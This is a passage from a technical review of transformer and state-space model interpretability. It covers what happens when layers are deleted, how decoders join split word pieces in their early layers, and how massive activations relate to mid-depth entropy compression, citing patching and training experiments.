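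ESM3, which takes protein structures as well as sequences, is an exception because its earliest layers had the weakest effects. The early layers of a deep residual network are therefore not necessarily fragile, and this can vary even among models of the same kind of data.

*Reaping the Fruits of LLM Pruning* reports that in the genome models DNABERT-2 and Nucleotide Transformer, removing a few "cornerstone" layers seriously damaged performance, while removing several others left it similar or better. Versions with only the cornerstone layers performed within 5 per cent of the original after fine-tuning. Because those versions were retrained, their results are weaker evidence about which layers the original models relied on.

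### The first and last layers

| Network | Deleting the first layer or block | Deleting a middle one | Deleting the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 54 blocks | little damage | little damage, except where the grid shrinks | little damage |
| Llama 2 7B | severe | mostly mild | clear damage |
| Vision transformers | clear damage | mild | mild |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, hybrid | severe | mostly mild, but severe at attention layer 15 | mild |
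| Falcon-H1-0.5B, hybrid | the most damaging recurrent path | moderate | mild |

The ResNet appears to lack a fragile first layer, perhaps because Veit and colleagues left in place the separate convolution that processes the image before the first block. The first transformer layer may do a similar job. Lad and colleagues' view of it as part of the embedding fits Pythia especially well, because Pythia's first MLP runs in parallel with attention and depends only on the current token. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 0 adds a vector about twice as long as the one it receives. Deleting the layer gives all later layers inputs of the wrong size and direction, regardless of what information it normally adds.

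Deleting the last layer of Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only that layer's attention gave 7.65, and removing only its MLP gave 12.35. Men and colleagues conclude that the final MLP works as part of the output step. That role is specific to predicting tokens, which may be why image classifiers can lose their last block more easily. However, the hybrids also predict tokens, and their late layers mattered less.

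For GPT-2 Medium, Garcia reports a KL divergence above 2 when the last layer is replaced with any other layer, or any other layer with the last. He also reports that the divergence stays below 0.10 for every pair of neighbouring layers except the first two. These claims contradict each other for the last two layers, which are also neighbours. The lower figure would fit Lad and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 models largely keep their predictions when those two layers are swapped.

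### Why tolerance does not establish stages

Deleting a layer removes its contribution and gives every later layer an input unlike those it received in training. Either effect can cause severe damage. Viespoli and Nanni trained new output layers for pruned models on 12 other image collections, and ViT-Base then withstood moderate deletions that had ruined its performance on ImageNet. The datasets differ, but part of the original damage probably came from a mismatch with the old output layer rather than a loss of information.

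Mild damage is just as ambiguous, because it can come from redundancy, from the cancellation that Patrawala and colleagues found in decoders, or from self-repair, in which other layers change their output to compensate. Lad and colleagues suspect that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, made GPT-2 more redundant than Pythia.

Some tolerance to layer removal may come from geometry. When a model normalises only the copy of the residual stream that enters each sublayer, the stream can keep growing. A contribution of length 1 at right angles to a vector of length 2 turns it by 27 degrees, but the same contribution turns a vector of length 10 by only 6 degrees. Men and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why deep layers in such models change their input so little. A later layer could therefore be easier to delete even if it did the same kind of work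 as an earlier one.

A network whose layers each make a small, independent contribution would therefore tolerate the loss of middle layers even if it had no stages. Deleting whole groups of layers is a better test, because a stage should be hard to replace even if its individual layers are not. *How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?* (2024) comes close to this test. It used similarity measurements to divide the layers of speech encoders into two blocks, and found that deleting 25 to 42 per cent of the layers preserved 95 per cent of performance. But performance collapsed once either block was completely removed, and in the large WavLM model it fell after only half of the first block was removed. The two blocks seem to do different work that the rest of the network cannot take over, although removing a whole block also makes the remaining layers' inputs less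 like those they received in training.

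## Interventions on early layers: where word pieces are joined

Deleting the first layer ruins most decoders, but it removes everything the layer does at once, so it can't show whether that layer joins word pieces. Testing this requires changing only the information that passes between the pieces. Recent work has done this in text decoders, in enough detail to ask whether other architectures join word pieces in a similar way.

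### One split word, step by step

Llama 2 7B has a single token for "poor", but it can also receive the word as "po" and "or". Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used artificial splits like this because the intact word shows the representation the model should produce. They measured the cosine similarity between the residual vector at the last piece in layer 30 of 32 and the vector for the intact word. The similarity was 0.91 for "po" + "or" but only 0.48 for "err" + "or".

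For the best-scoring fifth of splits, the model's top prediction for the next token matches its prediction after the intact word 78 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the worst-scoring fifth. In some failures, the model seems to treat the last piece as the start of a new word. For example, after "advance" + "d", Llama 2 predicts "raft" and "iet", as in "draft" and "diet".

"Poor" and "error" share the last piece "or", so any difference between their vectors at that piece must have come from the first piece through attention. Busigin and Pinter built 6,409 such pairs, each with one successful and one failed split. Another 6,254 pairs share the first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". In both sets they used activation patching, the method behind the factual-recall experiments on Mamba. They copied one component's output from the successful run into the failed run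 and measured how much this closed the gap between the two runs in similarity to the successful run's intact word.

The paper numbers layers from zero, so its layer 1 is the second layer. Before layer 1, the position of "or" holds nothing that distinguishes "poor" from "error", and patching it has no effect. In layer 1, a few attention heads at "or" read from "po" and add a small vector to the stream. Copying this attention output into the failed runs closes 53 per cent of the gap, raising the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. Copying the output of just three heads closes 39 per cent. The heads' output is not yet the word, since its cosine similarity to the intact word's embedding averages only 0.053.

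The MLP in layer 1 then combines this weak signal with the vector for "or". The pairs with a shared first piece separate the MLP's role from that of attention. In these pairs, patching the attention output closes 1 per cent of the gap, while patching the MLP output closes 53 per cent. When Busigin and Pinter scaled the MLP output up from zero, similarity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. This counts against the idea that the MLP detects the pieces and activates a stored word. By the end of layer 2, the vector at "or" contains enough information to close 80 per cent of the gap.

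The same attention patch closes only 6.2 per cent of the gap for ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 50.8 per cent for split words on a comparable measure.

### How many layers joining takes

In longer words, the middle pieces pass information along. Llama 2 closes 80 per cent of the gap for six-piece words only by layer 6. Corrupting all the middle positions of a five-piece word at once lowers the final similarity by up to 21 per cent.

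Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve decoders they tested, from eight families. The steps cannot always happen within one layer, because Pythia's MLPs run in parallel with attention and can only use attention output from earlier layers.

Models join the pieces of two-piece words over roughly the first 6 to 30 per cent of the network, and the depth depends on how the model represents position. GPT-2 and OPT add a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position, so how closely they match depends on the distance between tokens. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

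| Model | Position encoding | Layers | 80% closed, two pieces | 80% closed, four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | rotary | 28 | layer 1 | layer 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | rotary | 32 | layer 2 | layer 5 |
| Pythia-410M | rotary | 24 | layer 3 | layer 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | rotary | 32 | layer 3 | layer 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | layer 5 | layer 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned | 24 | layer 5 | layer 11 |
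| GPT-2 XL | learned | 48 | layer 7 | layer 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | learned | 32 | layer 10 | layer 14 |

Scale does not explain the differences, since the two Pythia models need the same number of layers although one is 17 times larger. This also counts against a strict depth account, because a stage tied to relative depth should occur at a different layer in the larger model. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with access to relative position can pick out the preceding token in one step, while a model with learned positions must first work out which token that is. They have not tested this, and no two of their models differ only in position encoding. The four-piece results also do not fit the word "early" well, since BLOOM reaches the 80 per cent mark only after its midpoint.

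A simple probe on these layers can predict whether joining will succeed. Busigin and Pinter subtracted the average vector of failed splits from that of successful ones, then scored new splits by how far they lay along the resulting direction. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AU-ROC), which is the chance that a random success outscores a random failure. In Llama 2 at layer 2, it was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. The researchers left out the middle 60 per cent of splits, which makes the task easier.

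The study's main limitation is that it tests only words that have their own token, and so appeared whole many times in the model's training data. Rare words and names that are always split into pieces may go through the same steps, but they have no single-token version to compare against. The study also covers only English.

### Reading the mechanism from the weights

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found part of the mechanism in the 12-layer GPT-2 without running the model. The input to the first attention layer at position i is xᵢ = (eᵢ + pᵢ)/σᵢ, where e is the token's embedding, p the position vector and σ the scale set by normalisation. A head's score for attending from position i back to position j, before the softmax, is

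sᵢⱼ = xᵢ W xⱼᵀ + b xⱼᵀ,

with W and b taken from the trained weights. Substituting for x splits the score into six terms. The term eᵢ W eⱼᵀ/(σᵢσⱼ) measures how well two tokens go together, wherever they stand. Two others, pᵢ W pⱼᵀ/(σᵢσⱼ) and b pⱼᵀ/σⱼ, measure the pull of position.

For the piece "iens", the token term in head 7 ranks "sap" first among all 50,257 tokens and "Al" second, giving "sapiens" and "Aliens". Over the whole vocabulary, this head's ranking has an AU-ROC of 0.88 for identifying pairs that are common in web text. Head 1 scores 0.40, mainly because it favours copies of the current token. The position terms add up to a preference for nearby tokens, so head 7 is set up to attend to a nearby token that fits the current piece.

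Attending to the right word piece is only the first step in joining the pieces. In the two larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, patching in the whole residual vector after layer 1 closed just 2.3 per cent of the gap. Kamoda and colleagues also point out that complete words don't need joining, but their analysis does not explain what turns the mechanism off for complete words. It may stay partly on, since for "Jackson" the same head ranks the whole words "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" highest.

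### Doing the joining for the model

If joining word pieces takes up layers, a model that is given the joined result should reach its later stages in earlier layers. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, trained mixture-of-experts decoders with a table called Engram. The table returns a learned vector for the last two or three tokens, and a gate controls how much of that vector is added to the residual stream. In a 12-layer model, a single table worked best at the second layer, which is also where Llama 2 begins to join word pieces, and helped less the deeper they placed it.

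They then compared a 27-billion-parameter Engram model, which contained two such tables, with a model of equal size and computing cost that had none. At the last token of a name, layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar, by CKA, to about layer 12 of the other model. The Engram model's provisional predictions were also closer to its final ones, most clearly in the early layers.

The paper reproduces an example from earlier work that suggests what the ordinary layers were doing. At the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales", a decoded description of the vector gives a country in layers 1 to 3, a royal title in layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself only in layer 6. Identifying her involves much more than joining word pieces. The table also stores facts, since the model kept only 29 to 44 per cent of its scores on factual tests with the table switched off. The seven-layer shift therefore overstates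 how many layers it takes just to join word pieces.

### Characters and bytes as a test

If models join word pieces because the tokenizer splits words, splitting the input more finely should make joining take more layers or happen deeper. The extra layers for four-piece words already suggest this. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the input further, giving ordinary subword models text as single characters. At every layer, they compared the vectors with the model's input embeddings and counted how many of the original tokens were among the five closest matches at any position.

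On an easy science exam, Gemma-2-9B recovered up to 97 per cent of the tokens, most of them in early layers. Llama-3.2-3B recovered about a quarter in early layers and reached 70 per cent after a second rise in the middle to late layers. When Yang and colleagues blocked attention between characters of the same word in the first five layers, recovery fell in all three models they tested. Accuracy also fell sharply when the block ran from an early layer onwards, but much less when it covered only later layers. As written, their formula also stops a character from attending to itself, which could add to the damage.

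Token recovery only partly explains how models handle character-level input. Qwen2.5-7B recovered only 54 per cent of the tokens but lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama lost 35.8. These models were trained on subwords, so they had a vocabulary to recover.

A model trained on bytes has no such vocabulary. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a 28-layer decoder with a mix of attention and Gated DeltaNet layers and one billion parameters on raw bytes. They asked it to copy phrases such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily" with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention from several successive bytes went to the same few positions, near the ends of the original words. The model had apparently joined the bytes of each word at those positions without a tokenizer.

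To test whether later layers can work from such summaries, the team averaged the prompt's vectors over spans of about four bytes, ran a block of layers on the averages alone, and added the resulting changes back to each byte's vector. They did not retrain the model. It still performed well only when the block started at about layer 17 or later. Scores stayed close to normal when layers 21 to 27 ran on averages. The same procedure greatly reduced the performance of a subword model of the same size at almost any depth.

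Layer 17 of 28 is far deeper than the point where Llama 2 finishes joining two pieces, as the tokenizer account predicts. But the experiment gives only a loose upper limit on where joining ends, because earlier layers might need individual bytes for other reasons. The comparison with the subword model is also uneven, because four subwords usually cover several words, so averaging them destroys much more information than averaging four bytes. Joining might take the byte model even more layers if its input embeddings didn't include short byte sequences and its convolutions covered 4 positions instead of 16.

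### Local mixing in other architectures

The best-documented uses of Mamba's convolution are in late layers, although it seems well suited to joining neighbouring tokens early on. Wang and colleagues, whose sparse autoencoders matched Pythia's features with Mamba's, also patched individual paths in a 24-layer Mamba while it continued a repeated sequence. In this task, the model sees A followed by B and must predict B when A returns. The convolution in layer 17 merges A and B before the pair enters the running state. In a larger Mamba, *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) provides evidence that the convolution in layer 39 moves information about a name to the next position. Local mixing in Mamba is therefore not confined to early layers.

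Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, does not depend heavily on the convolution either. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) found that removing it from a 14.5-million-parameter model raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 27.55 to 30.68, but at 110 million parameters perplexity rose only from 21.38 to 21.46. The rest of the larger network can evidently do most of the local mixing. No one seems to have run a version of the "po" + "or" experiment on either model, so the evidence for early joining in Mamba is still indirect and comes from factual recall.

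In a bidirectional encoder, an earlier piece such as "po" can attend to a later one such as "or", as well as the reverse, so information about the word need not collect at its last piece. The evidence here is correlational. Kamoda and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the encoder RoBERTa learns wave-shaped position vectors that favour nearby tokens. *DecBERT* (2022) made BERT's first two layers one-directional to improve how the model handles word order, not to test how it joins pieces.

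For images, the evidence of local attention in Perception Encoder's earlier layers is observational. *MambaOut* (2024) intervened on a vision transformer by letting each patch attend only to itself and earlier patches, and classification accuracy fell. This shows that context on both sides helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the early layers.

The closest causal parallel is in protein models. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) hid one amino acid in a segment that occurs twice in a protein, to find which components of two masked encoders, ESM-3 and ESM-C, help restore it. They estimated each component's effect with a gradient-based approximation to patching, then checked the selected components by replacing the activations of all the others. In early layers, heads that attend to positions a fixed distance away and neurons that respond to chemically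 similar amino acids establish the local context. In the middle layers, other heads find the matching position in the other copy of the segment and retrieve the amino acid there.

Of the 149 heads that mattered consistently in ESM-3, 99 attend to positions at fixed distances. These heads occur at all depths, so local mixing starts early and continues in later layers, as in Mamba. The experiment doesn't show that neighbouring amino acids fuse into a single unit, as "po" and "or" do. Nainani, Reimer and colleagues provide closer evidence in *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, where patching suggests that short motifs gate the recognition of larger protein domains. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* reports that ESM-2 predicts contacts between two segments best when the input includes the amino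 acids right beside them. That experiment changed only the input, so it doesn't show which layers use those amino acids.

### A language-specific job or early local mixing

Joining word pieces is best understood as one case of building larger units from neighbouring tokens. Protein models process local context in their early layers although their tokens are never fragments, and a byte model assembles bytes into words although no tokenizer split those words. In GPT-2, the head that pairs "sap" with "iens" also pairs "Michael" with "Jackson". The tokenizer determines how much of this work is left for the layers, and so how far into the network it extends.

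The strongest evidence that detokenization is a separate stage is the weak effect of Busigin and Pinter's patch on ordinary word pairs. But "the" and "a" hardly change what "cat" means, so there was little to transfer. Names such as "Peter Jackson" and "Michael Jackson" would be a fairer comparison, since they share a last word but refer to different people. If the layer-1 patch worked as well on these names as on "poor" and "error", there would be little reason to treat detokenization as a separate stage.

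## Experiments on the cause of mid-depth compression

The compression valley is deep in Pythia, probably flat in Mamba and absent in BERT, but comparing finished models cannot show whether the objective, attention or the residual stream causes it. Because the valley is a drop in one computed quantity, researchers can work out what would make it drop, remove the suspected cause from a trained model, and train new models without it.

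### One long vector is enough

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a single very long token vector forces matrix entropy down. Let x₀ be the first token's vector at some layer, M its squared length, and R the total squared length of all the other tokens' vectors. Let α be the share of R that lies along the direction of x₀. The largest singular value then satisfies

σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

The proof is short. σ₁² is the largest total squared length that the rows of the matrix have along any one direction, and along x₀'s own direction the total is already M + αR. Since the whole matrix has squared length M + R, the dominant direction's share is at least

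p = (M + αR) / (M + R),

which limits the entropy to

H ≤ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(r − 1),

where r is the rank of the matrix. The last term allows for the most even possible spread over the remaining directions.

Suppose a text has 101 tokens, the first vector has length 100, and the others have length 1 and lie at right angles to it. Then M is 10,000, R is 100 and p is 0.99, so the entropy is at most 0.10, compared with a maximum of 4.62 for 101 tokens. If the first vector has length 10 instead, M equals R and the limit is 3.0, which is too high to be much of a valley. The limit also depends on text length. With 1,000 other tokens and a first vector of length 100, it rises to 0.93 out of 6.91, or from 2 to 13 per cent of the maximum. Valleys measured on texts of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable.

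In the same example, the entropy depends little on the other 100 tokens. H is 0.056 if they all point in one direction and 0.101 if they point in 100 perpendicular directions. Without the first token's row, H would be 0 in the first case and 4.6 in the second. A layer with a massive activation can therefore have near-zero entropy whether the other tokens have collapsed completely or not at all.

### Removing the long vector

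Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six decoders, from Pythia 410M to Llama 3 8B, on 7,500 school mathematics problems. The length of the first token's vector jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually in layers 0 to 5, and entropy falls at the same point. Across layers, the change in length and the change in entropy had an average correlation of −0.9 (± 0.18). The correlation between length and attention sinks was weaker, at 0.58 (± 0.25). In Pythia 410M, the jump always comes at layer 5, whatever the text, and first appears about 1,000 steps into training. Results on code, web text and harder mathematics were very similar.

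To test for a cause, the paper removes what the MLP adds to the first token at the layer where the massive activation forms, leaving everything else in place. In Llama 3 8B, where this is layer 0, entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, the first token's vector stayed within twice the length of the others, and the attention sinks disappeared. The paper gives these entropies in bits, but they are more likely normalised values from 0 to 1, as in its main plots, because half a bit would itself be a severe collapse.

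In other models, including Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activation builds up in several steps, so blocking one step only reduced the drop in entropy, and removing it required blocking more than one. In some models, attention sinks remained even after the entropy had recovered.

In the GPT-OSS models, each attention head has a learned "sink" score that can absorb attention, so no token has to. The first token still becomes a sink in the middle layers, and the massive activations and the valley remain. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that the score cannot replace the first token because it carries no vector, while the first token also supplies a constant that later layers can use. This explanation is a guess, but the valley's persistence shows that adding another sink for attention is not enough to remove it.

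Most of the valley in Llama 3 8B therefore comes from one row of the matrix. It is less certain how the remaining tokens behave in the intact model, because the ablation may damage the model. For example, when Su and colleagues removed the super experts that create massive activations in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model's mathematics score fell by more than half.

A less invasive test would leave the model unchanged and delete the first token's row before computing the entropy. No one appears to have published that measurement. Researchers would also have to identify the right row to delete, because *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that the token with the largest activations is not always the first.

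### How a massive activation forms

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations to one or two early sublayers in each of several Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the source is the MLP of the second layer, the layer where Busigin and Pinter found word pieces joining. The residual stream carries the huge values forward until the MLP of layer 31 of 32 adds values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, the MLP of layer 7 creates the huge values, and the MLPs of layers 35 and 36 cancel them.

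These MLPs multiply two linear functions of their input h, one of which first passes through the SiLU function. For the tokens in question SiLU changes almost nothing, so the output is close to a quadratic function of h. In a few coordinates k it is approximately

output_k ≈ λ_k (s · h)²,

where λ_k is unusually large and s is a direction that all these coordinates share. After normalisation, h has a squared length of 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. A vector pointing exactly along s gives (s · h)² = 4,096, while one pointing in a random direction gives about 1. The same weights can thus produce an enormous output for one token and an ordinary output for the rest.

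The first token reaches this direction because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is always 1, so each early attention layer applies the same matrix to its normalised vector in every text. In all seven models tested, more than 98 per cent of the vocabulary triggered a massive activation when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can trigger one elsewhere because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which therefore transform them in nearly the same way.

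Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found a similar origin in Qwen3-4B. At layer 7, the normalisation step before the MLP enlarges the first token's vector more than the others, and the MLP then amplifies the difference. After this layer, the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction whatever the text. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B need several steps, so the "single layer" of the title does not fit every model.

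Depth also plays a part. In small transformers trained on an artificial task, *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found such peaks with three or more layers but not with one or two. This threshold is too low to explain why some deep models have large outliers and others do not.

### Training models without the outlier

Sun and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter decoders from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time. The standard model, like Pythia, normalises only the input to each sublayer. One alternative also normalises the output before adding it. A variant of that design restricts the input normalisation to the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to compute its weights. Another replaces normalisation with a bounded function applied to each coordinate. The last keeps the standard normalisation but can scale down each attention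 head according to the current token.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Output also normalised | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Output, queries and keys normalised | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Bounded function | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |

All these models predict the next token about equally well, yet their largest activations differ by a factor of up to 40. A decoder can therefore learn to predict the next token well without developing huge outliers. This weakens the claim that autoregression causes the valley, and supports the suspicion that BERT's entropy stays high because of where the model normalises.

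Linking the outliers to the valley is an inference, because Sun and colleagues reported activation sizes, not matrix entropy. By the theorem, a smaller M relative to R loosens the limit on entropy, but an activation of 520 could still dominate if the other vectors are short enough.

The kind of MLP matters less. Outliers also appeared in models whose MLPs had no non-linear function, and in models built from attention alone, although they reached only about 640 to 690 and grew over several layers.

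Conversely, sinks can weaken while massive activations grow. When the training loss included only predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context, the sink ratio fell to 13 per cent but the largest activation rose to 38,470. The two occur on the same token in most decoders but do not depend on each other, and the theorem ties the valley to the length of the vector, not to the attention it receives.

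The role of weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step, is unsettled. The subtitle of *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* attributes growth to weight decay. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, however, turning weight decay off raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, so growth does not require it.

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, was more sceptical that redesign could remove outliers. He split the residual stream into a scratch stream, which layers can write to and erase from, and a protected stream, which layers can only add to. The model reads its prediction from the protected stream alone. If outliers arise because one stream has to hold both intermediate work and the prediction, the protected stream should not have them. At 290 million parameters, the largest coordinate was 28 times the median in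 a standard transformer and 7 times the median in the protected stream. The remaining outlier was more concentrated on the first token, and penalising writes to the protected stream concentrated it further.

Vemula infers that the outlier probably has a function. There is reason to doubt this, because in his own comparison, normalising queries and keys reduced the ratio to 6.8 and removed the concentration on the first token, with no clear loss in prediction. The protected stream may also have inherited its outlier from the scratch stream, since it receives its content from that stream through a map that starts as a plain copy, and the largest coordinate is the same in both. The models were also weak, and the 290-million-parameter versions had a perplexity of about 56, worse than the 41 of the 160-million-parameter versions.

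A trained model can still depend on an outlier that a differently trained one would not need. Shi and colleagues masked (set to zero) coordinates of the first token's input to attention in every layer after the massive activation forms. Masking 10 to 70 per cent of the coordinates raised Qwen3-4B's average score on five benchmarks from 64.4 to between 64.6 and 64.9, while masking all of them cut it to 37.9. The model scored 62.2 when it was fine-tuned with the full mask in place, so most of the damage came from removing something the existing weights relied on.

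### A narrower middle with a shallower valley

*Variable-Width Transformers* removes the near-total collapse in another way. The layers narrow gradually to 30 per cent of the normal width at three-quarters of the depth, then widen again. The residual stream keeps its full width, but a narrow layer reads and writes only some of its coordinates. The others pass unchanged to the next layer wide enough to use them.

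At two billion parameters, this design lowered the training loss from 2.751 to 2.726 with the same number of parameters and 2.5 per cent less computation. Average accuracy on 11 benchmarks rose from 56.1 to 57.2 per cent. The opposite shape, with a wide middle, did worse in tests at 500 million parameters. The researchers had expected it to do better because they associated middle layers with meaning.

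This model avoids the standard model's near-zero entropy, so good prediction evidently does not require a deep entropy valley. It is less clear whether the middle layers themselves compress less, because the researchers computed entropy over the whole stream. At the narrowest point, more than two-thirds of the coordinates hold values from earlier layers that the current layer cannot change, and these values alone could keep the entropy up.

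According to the logit lens, the variable-width model also gives the correct token a higher probability through much of the network. The entropy of its provisional predictions still falls in the last layers, but less steeply. Because the design changes the width of every layer at once, this result does not show that the valley causes sharp late changes in ordinary decoders.

### Outliers in encoders, image models and Mamba

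In BERT, every token can attend to every other, so the first token is not processed the same way in every text. Vemula cites earlier work in which a few outlying coordinates dominated BERT's vectors and removing them disrupted the model. Outlying coordinates do not imply an outlying token, though, and BERT's high, flat entropy suggests that no single token's vector is long enough to dominate the matrix.

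Vision transformers have outlying tokens. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) describes a few "massive" image patches that receive a large share of the other patches' attention. When the researchers masked these patches, others became massive in a roughly fixed order. Outliers can therefore form without causal masking, though causal masking explains why the outlier in a decoder is usually the first token.

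Several massive tokens may compress a matrix less than one does. If ten equally long vectors point in perpendicular directions, the entropy can be as high as ln 10, or about 2.3, but if they all point the same way, they compress the matrix as much as a single vector would. In Llama 2 7B, massive tokens become nearly parallel after the early MLP acts on them. The depth of the valley caused by massive patches in an image would depend on whether they also become nearly parallel.

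For Mamba, the theorem's alignment term α may matter more than the length of any vector. Even if all tokens have the same length, the entropy falls to zero as they turn towards a common line. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* proves that this can happen in a simplified Mamba with continuous depth, vectors normalised to length 1 and, in the basic version, the same weights throughout. Under further conditions on the weights, the later tokens converge exponentially fast to the first token's direction or its opposite from almost any starting arrangement.

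This compression builds up with depth and is strongest at the end. That matches the late fall in effective rank that Hoang and colleagues measured in most state-space models, whereas effective rank in transformers dips at mid-depth. The match is only suggestive, because real Mamba blocks have gates, convolutions and different weights at each depth. The theorem would also have to account for DeltaNet, which shows almost no late fall.

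Mamba also has outliers. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), which investigates a sink-like effect in the state of Mamba-2, cites earlier work that found extreme values in the inputs to the recurrence. Those values are inside the block, so they don't necessarily produce a vector with a large norm in the residual stream.

### Compression and the quality of embeddings

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used these results to build a general account of depth called Mix-Compress-Refine. In the first 20 per cent of the layers or less, attention is broad and tokens exchange information. The massive activation then appears, and from about 20 to 85 per cent of the depth, the sinks receive most of the attention, so tokens mix less. In the last 15 per cent, the other tokens' vectors catch up in length, entropy rises again, and many heads attend sharply to the current or previous token.

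The boundaries of these phases follow the massive activation, which limits the models this account can cover. A decoder trained with extra normalisation has much smaller outliers and predicts just as well. It either goes through the same phases without the usual marker or does not need them. The narrowing of attention could be tested separately in most of the redesigned models, because they kept their attention sinks.

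Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also repeated the 32 embedding tasks of Skean and colleagues on larger decoders. The best layers lay between 25 and 75 per cent of the depth and performed 10 to 20 per cent better than early or late ones. Linear probes on multiple-choice questions were most accurate in the same range. When the larger models answered the questions through the logit lens, accuracy stayed flat until about the midpoint and then rose towards the end. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues conclude that compression helps embeddings by discarding irrelevant detail, while generation needs the later expansion.

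In tests by Rizwan and colleagues, by contrast, models cleanly separated paraphrases from similarly worded distractors only after entropy had begun to rise. Linear probes also had the most trouble recovering the input tokens in the middle layers, so those layers had not simply replaced information about wording with information about meaning. Not every task followed this pattern, as reranking scores hardly changed with depth and clustering scores generally rose.

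Part of the disagreement comes from how broadly one defines the compressed phase. In Mix-Compress-Refine it covers 65 per cent of the network, so a peak at 70 per cent of the depth counts as part of that phase even if it comes well after the entropy minimum. The two groups still disagree about the layers around the midpoint.

The massive activation may also have caused part of the mid-depth dip in Rizwan and colleagues' paraphrase test directly, because it distorts averages over a sentence's tokens. In the earlier example with 101 tokens, the first vector adds a length of 100 to the sum, and the other 100 vectors together add about 10 if they are unrelated. The distortion weakens in longer sentences, so a paraphrase longer than the original can be farther from it than a distractor of the same length as the original.

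The last token's vector does not contain the first token's row, so it can partly test whether that outlier causes the mid-depth dip seen with averaged embeddings. With last-token embeddings, success at separating paraphrases from distractors usually stagnated or rose slowly at mid-depth instead of dipping, as expected if the outlier causes some of the dip. It cannot cause all of it, because the Gemma 3 model with two-way attention also dipped while its entropy stayed roughly constant. Averages also did better than last tokens overall, so the distortion does not outweigh the benefit of using the whole sentence.

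If compression itself improves embeddings, models without massive activations should have worse embeddings in their middle layers. Sun and colleagues' standard and output-normalised decoders would test this well, since they have the same size, data and objective, but their largest activations differ sevenfold.

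## Training experiments: the same network with different objectives

The cleanest test of whether autoregression causes the layer profiles seen in decoders is to change only a network's training objective and keep its design the same. Comparisons of finished models such as AIM and MAE cannot isolate the objective in this way.

It is hard to change only the objective, because switching objectives usually also changes the attention mask, the input and the number of positions in each text that contribute to the loss. A model that predicts the next token needs a causal mask, which stops each position from attending to later ones, because otherwise it could copy the answer. Masked training normally uses two-way attention, gives the model corrupted text and computes the loss at only some positions.

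### One transformer, three objectives

In an early experiment, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained three versions of a six-layer transformer, one each for next-token prediction, masked prediction and translation from English. All three started with the same weights and learned from the same sentences. For translation, the researchers studied the encoder, which reads the English sentence and passes its vectors to a separate decoder.

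They measured how much each layer's vectors reveal about the token at the same position by sorting the vectors of the 1,000 most frequent tokens into 10,000 clusters and computing the mutual information between cluster and token. Under next-token training, this information fell steadily with depth. In the translation encoder it fell much less. Under masked training it fell at first, then rose again in the top two layers. A second test, of whether a vector's nearest neighbours came from the same word, gave very similar curves.

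Information about the input can return at a single position in the masked model because that position can recover it from the vectors around it. A layer cannot, however, add information about the input that the previous layer has lost from all positions taken together.

The most useful comparison is between the masked model and the translation encoder. Both have two-way attention, so the attention mask cannot explain why only the masked model rebuilds the token's identity. The difference probably comes from what the last layer must produce, since the masked model has to predict a token there, while the translation encoder only has to provide representations for a decoder.

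Some other differences come from the damaged input. Rare tokens strongly influenced the vectors of other tokens from the first layer on in the next-token and translation models, but not in the masked model. When Voita and colleagues retrained the first two models with 10 per cent of the input tokens replaced at random, this strong influence disappeared. A model can therefore treat rare tokens as the masked model does without being trained to predict masked tokens.

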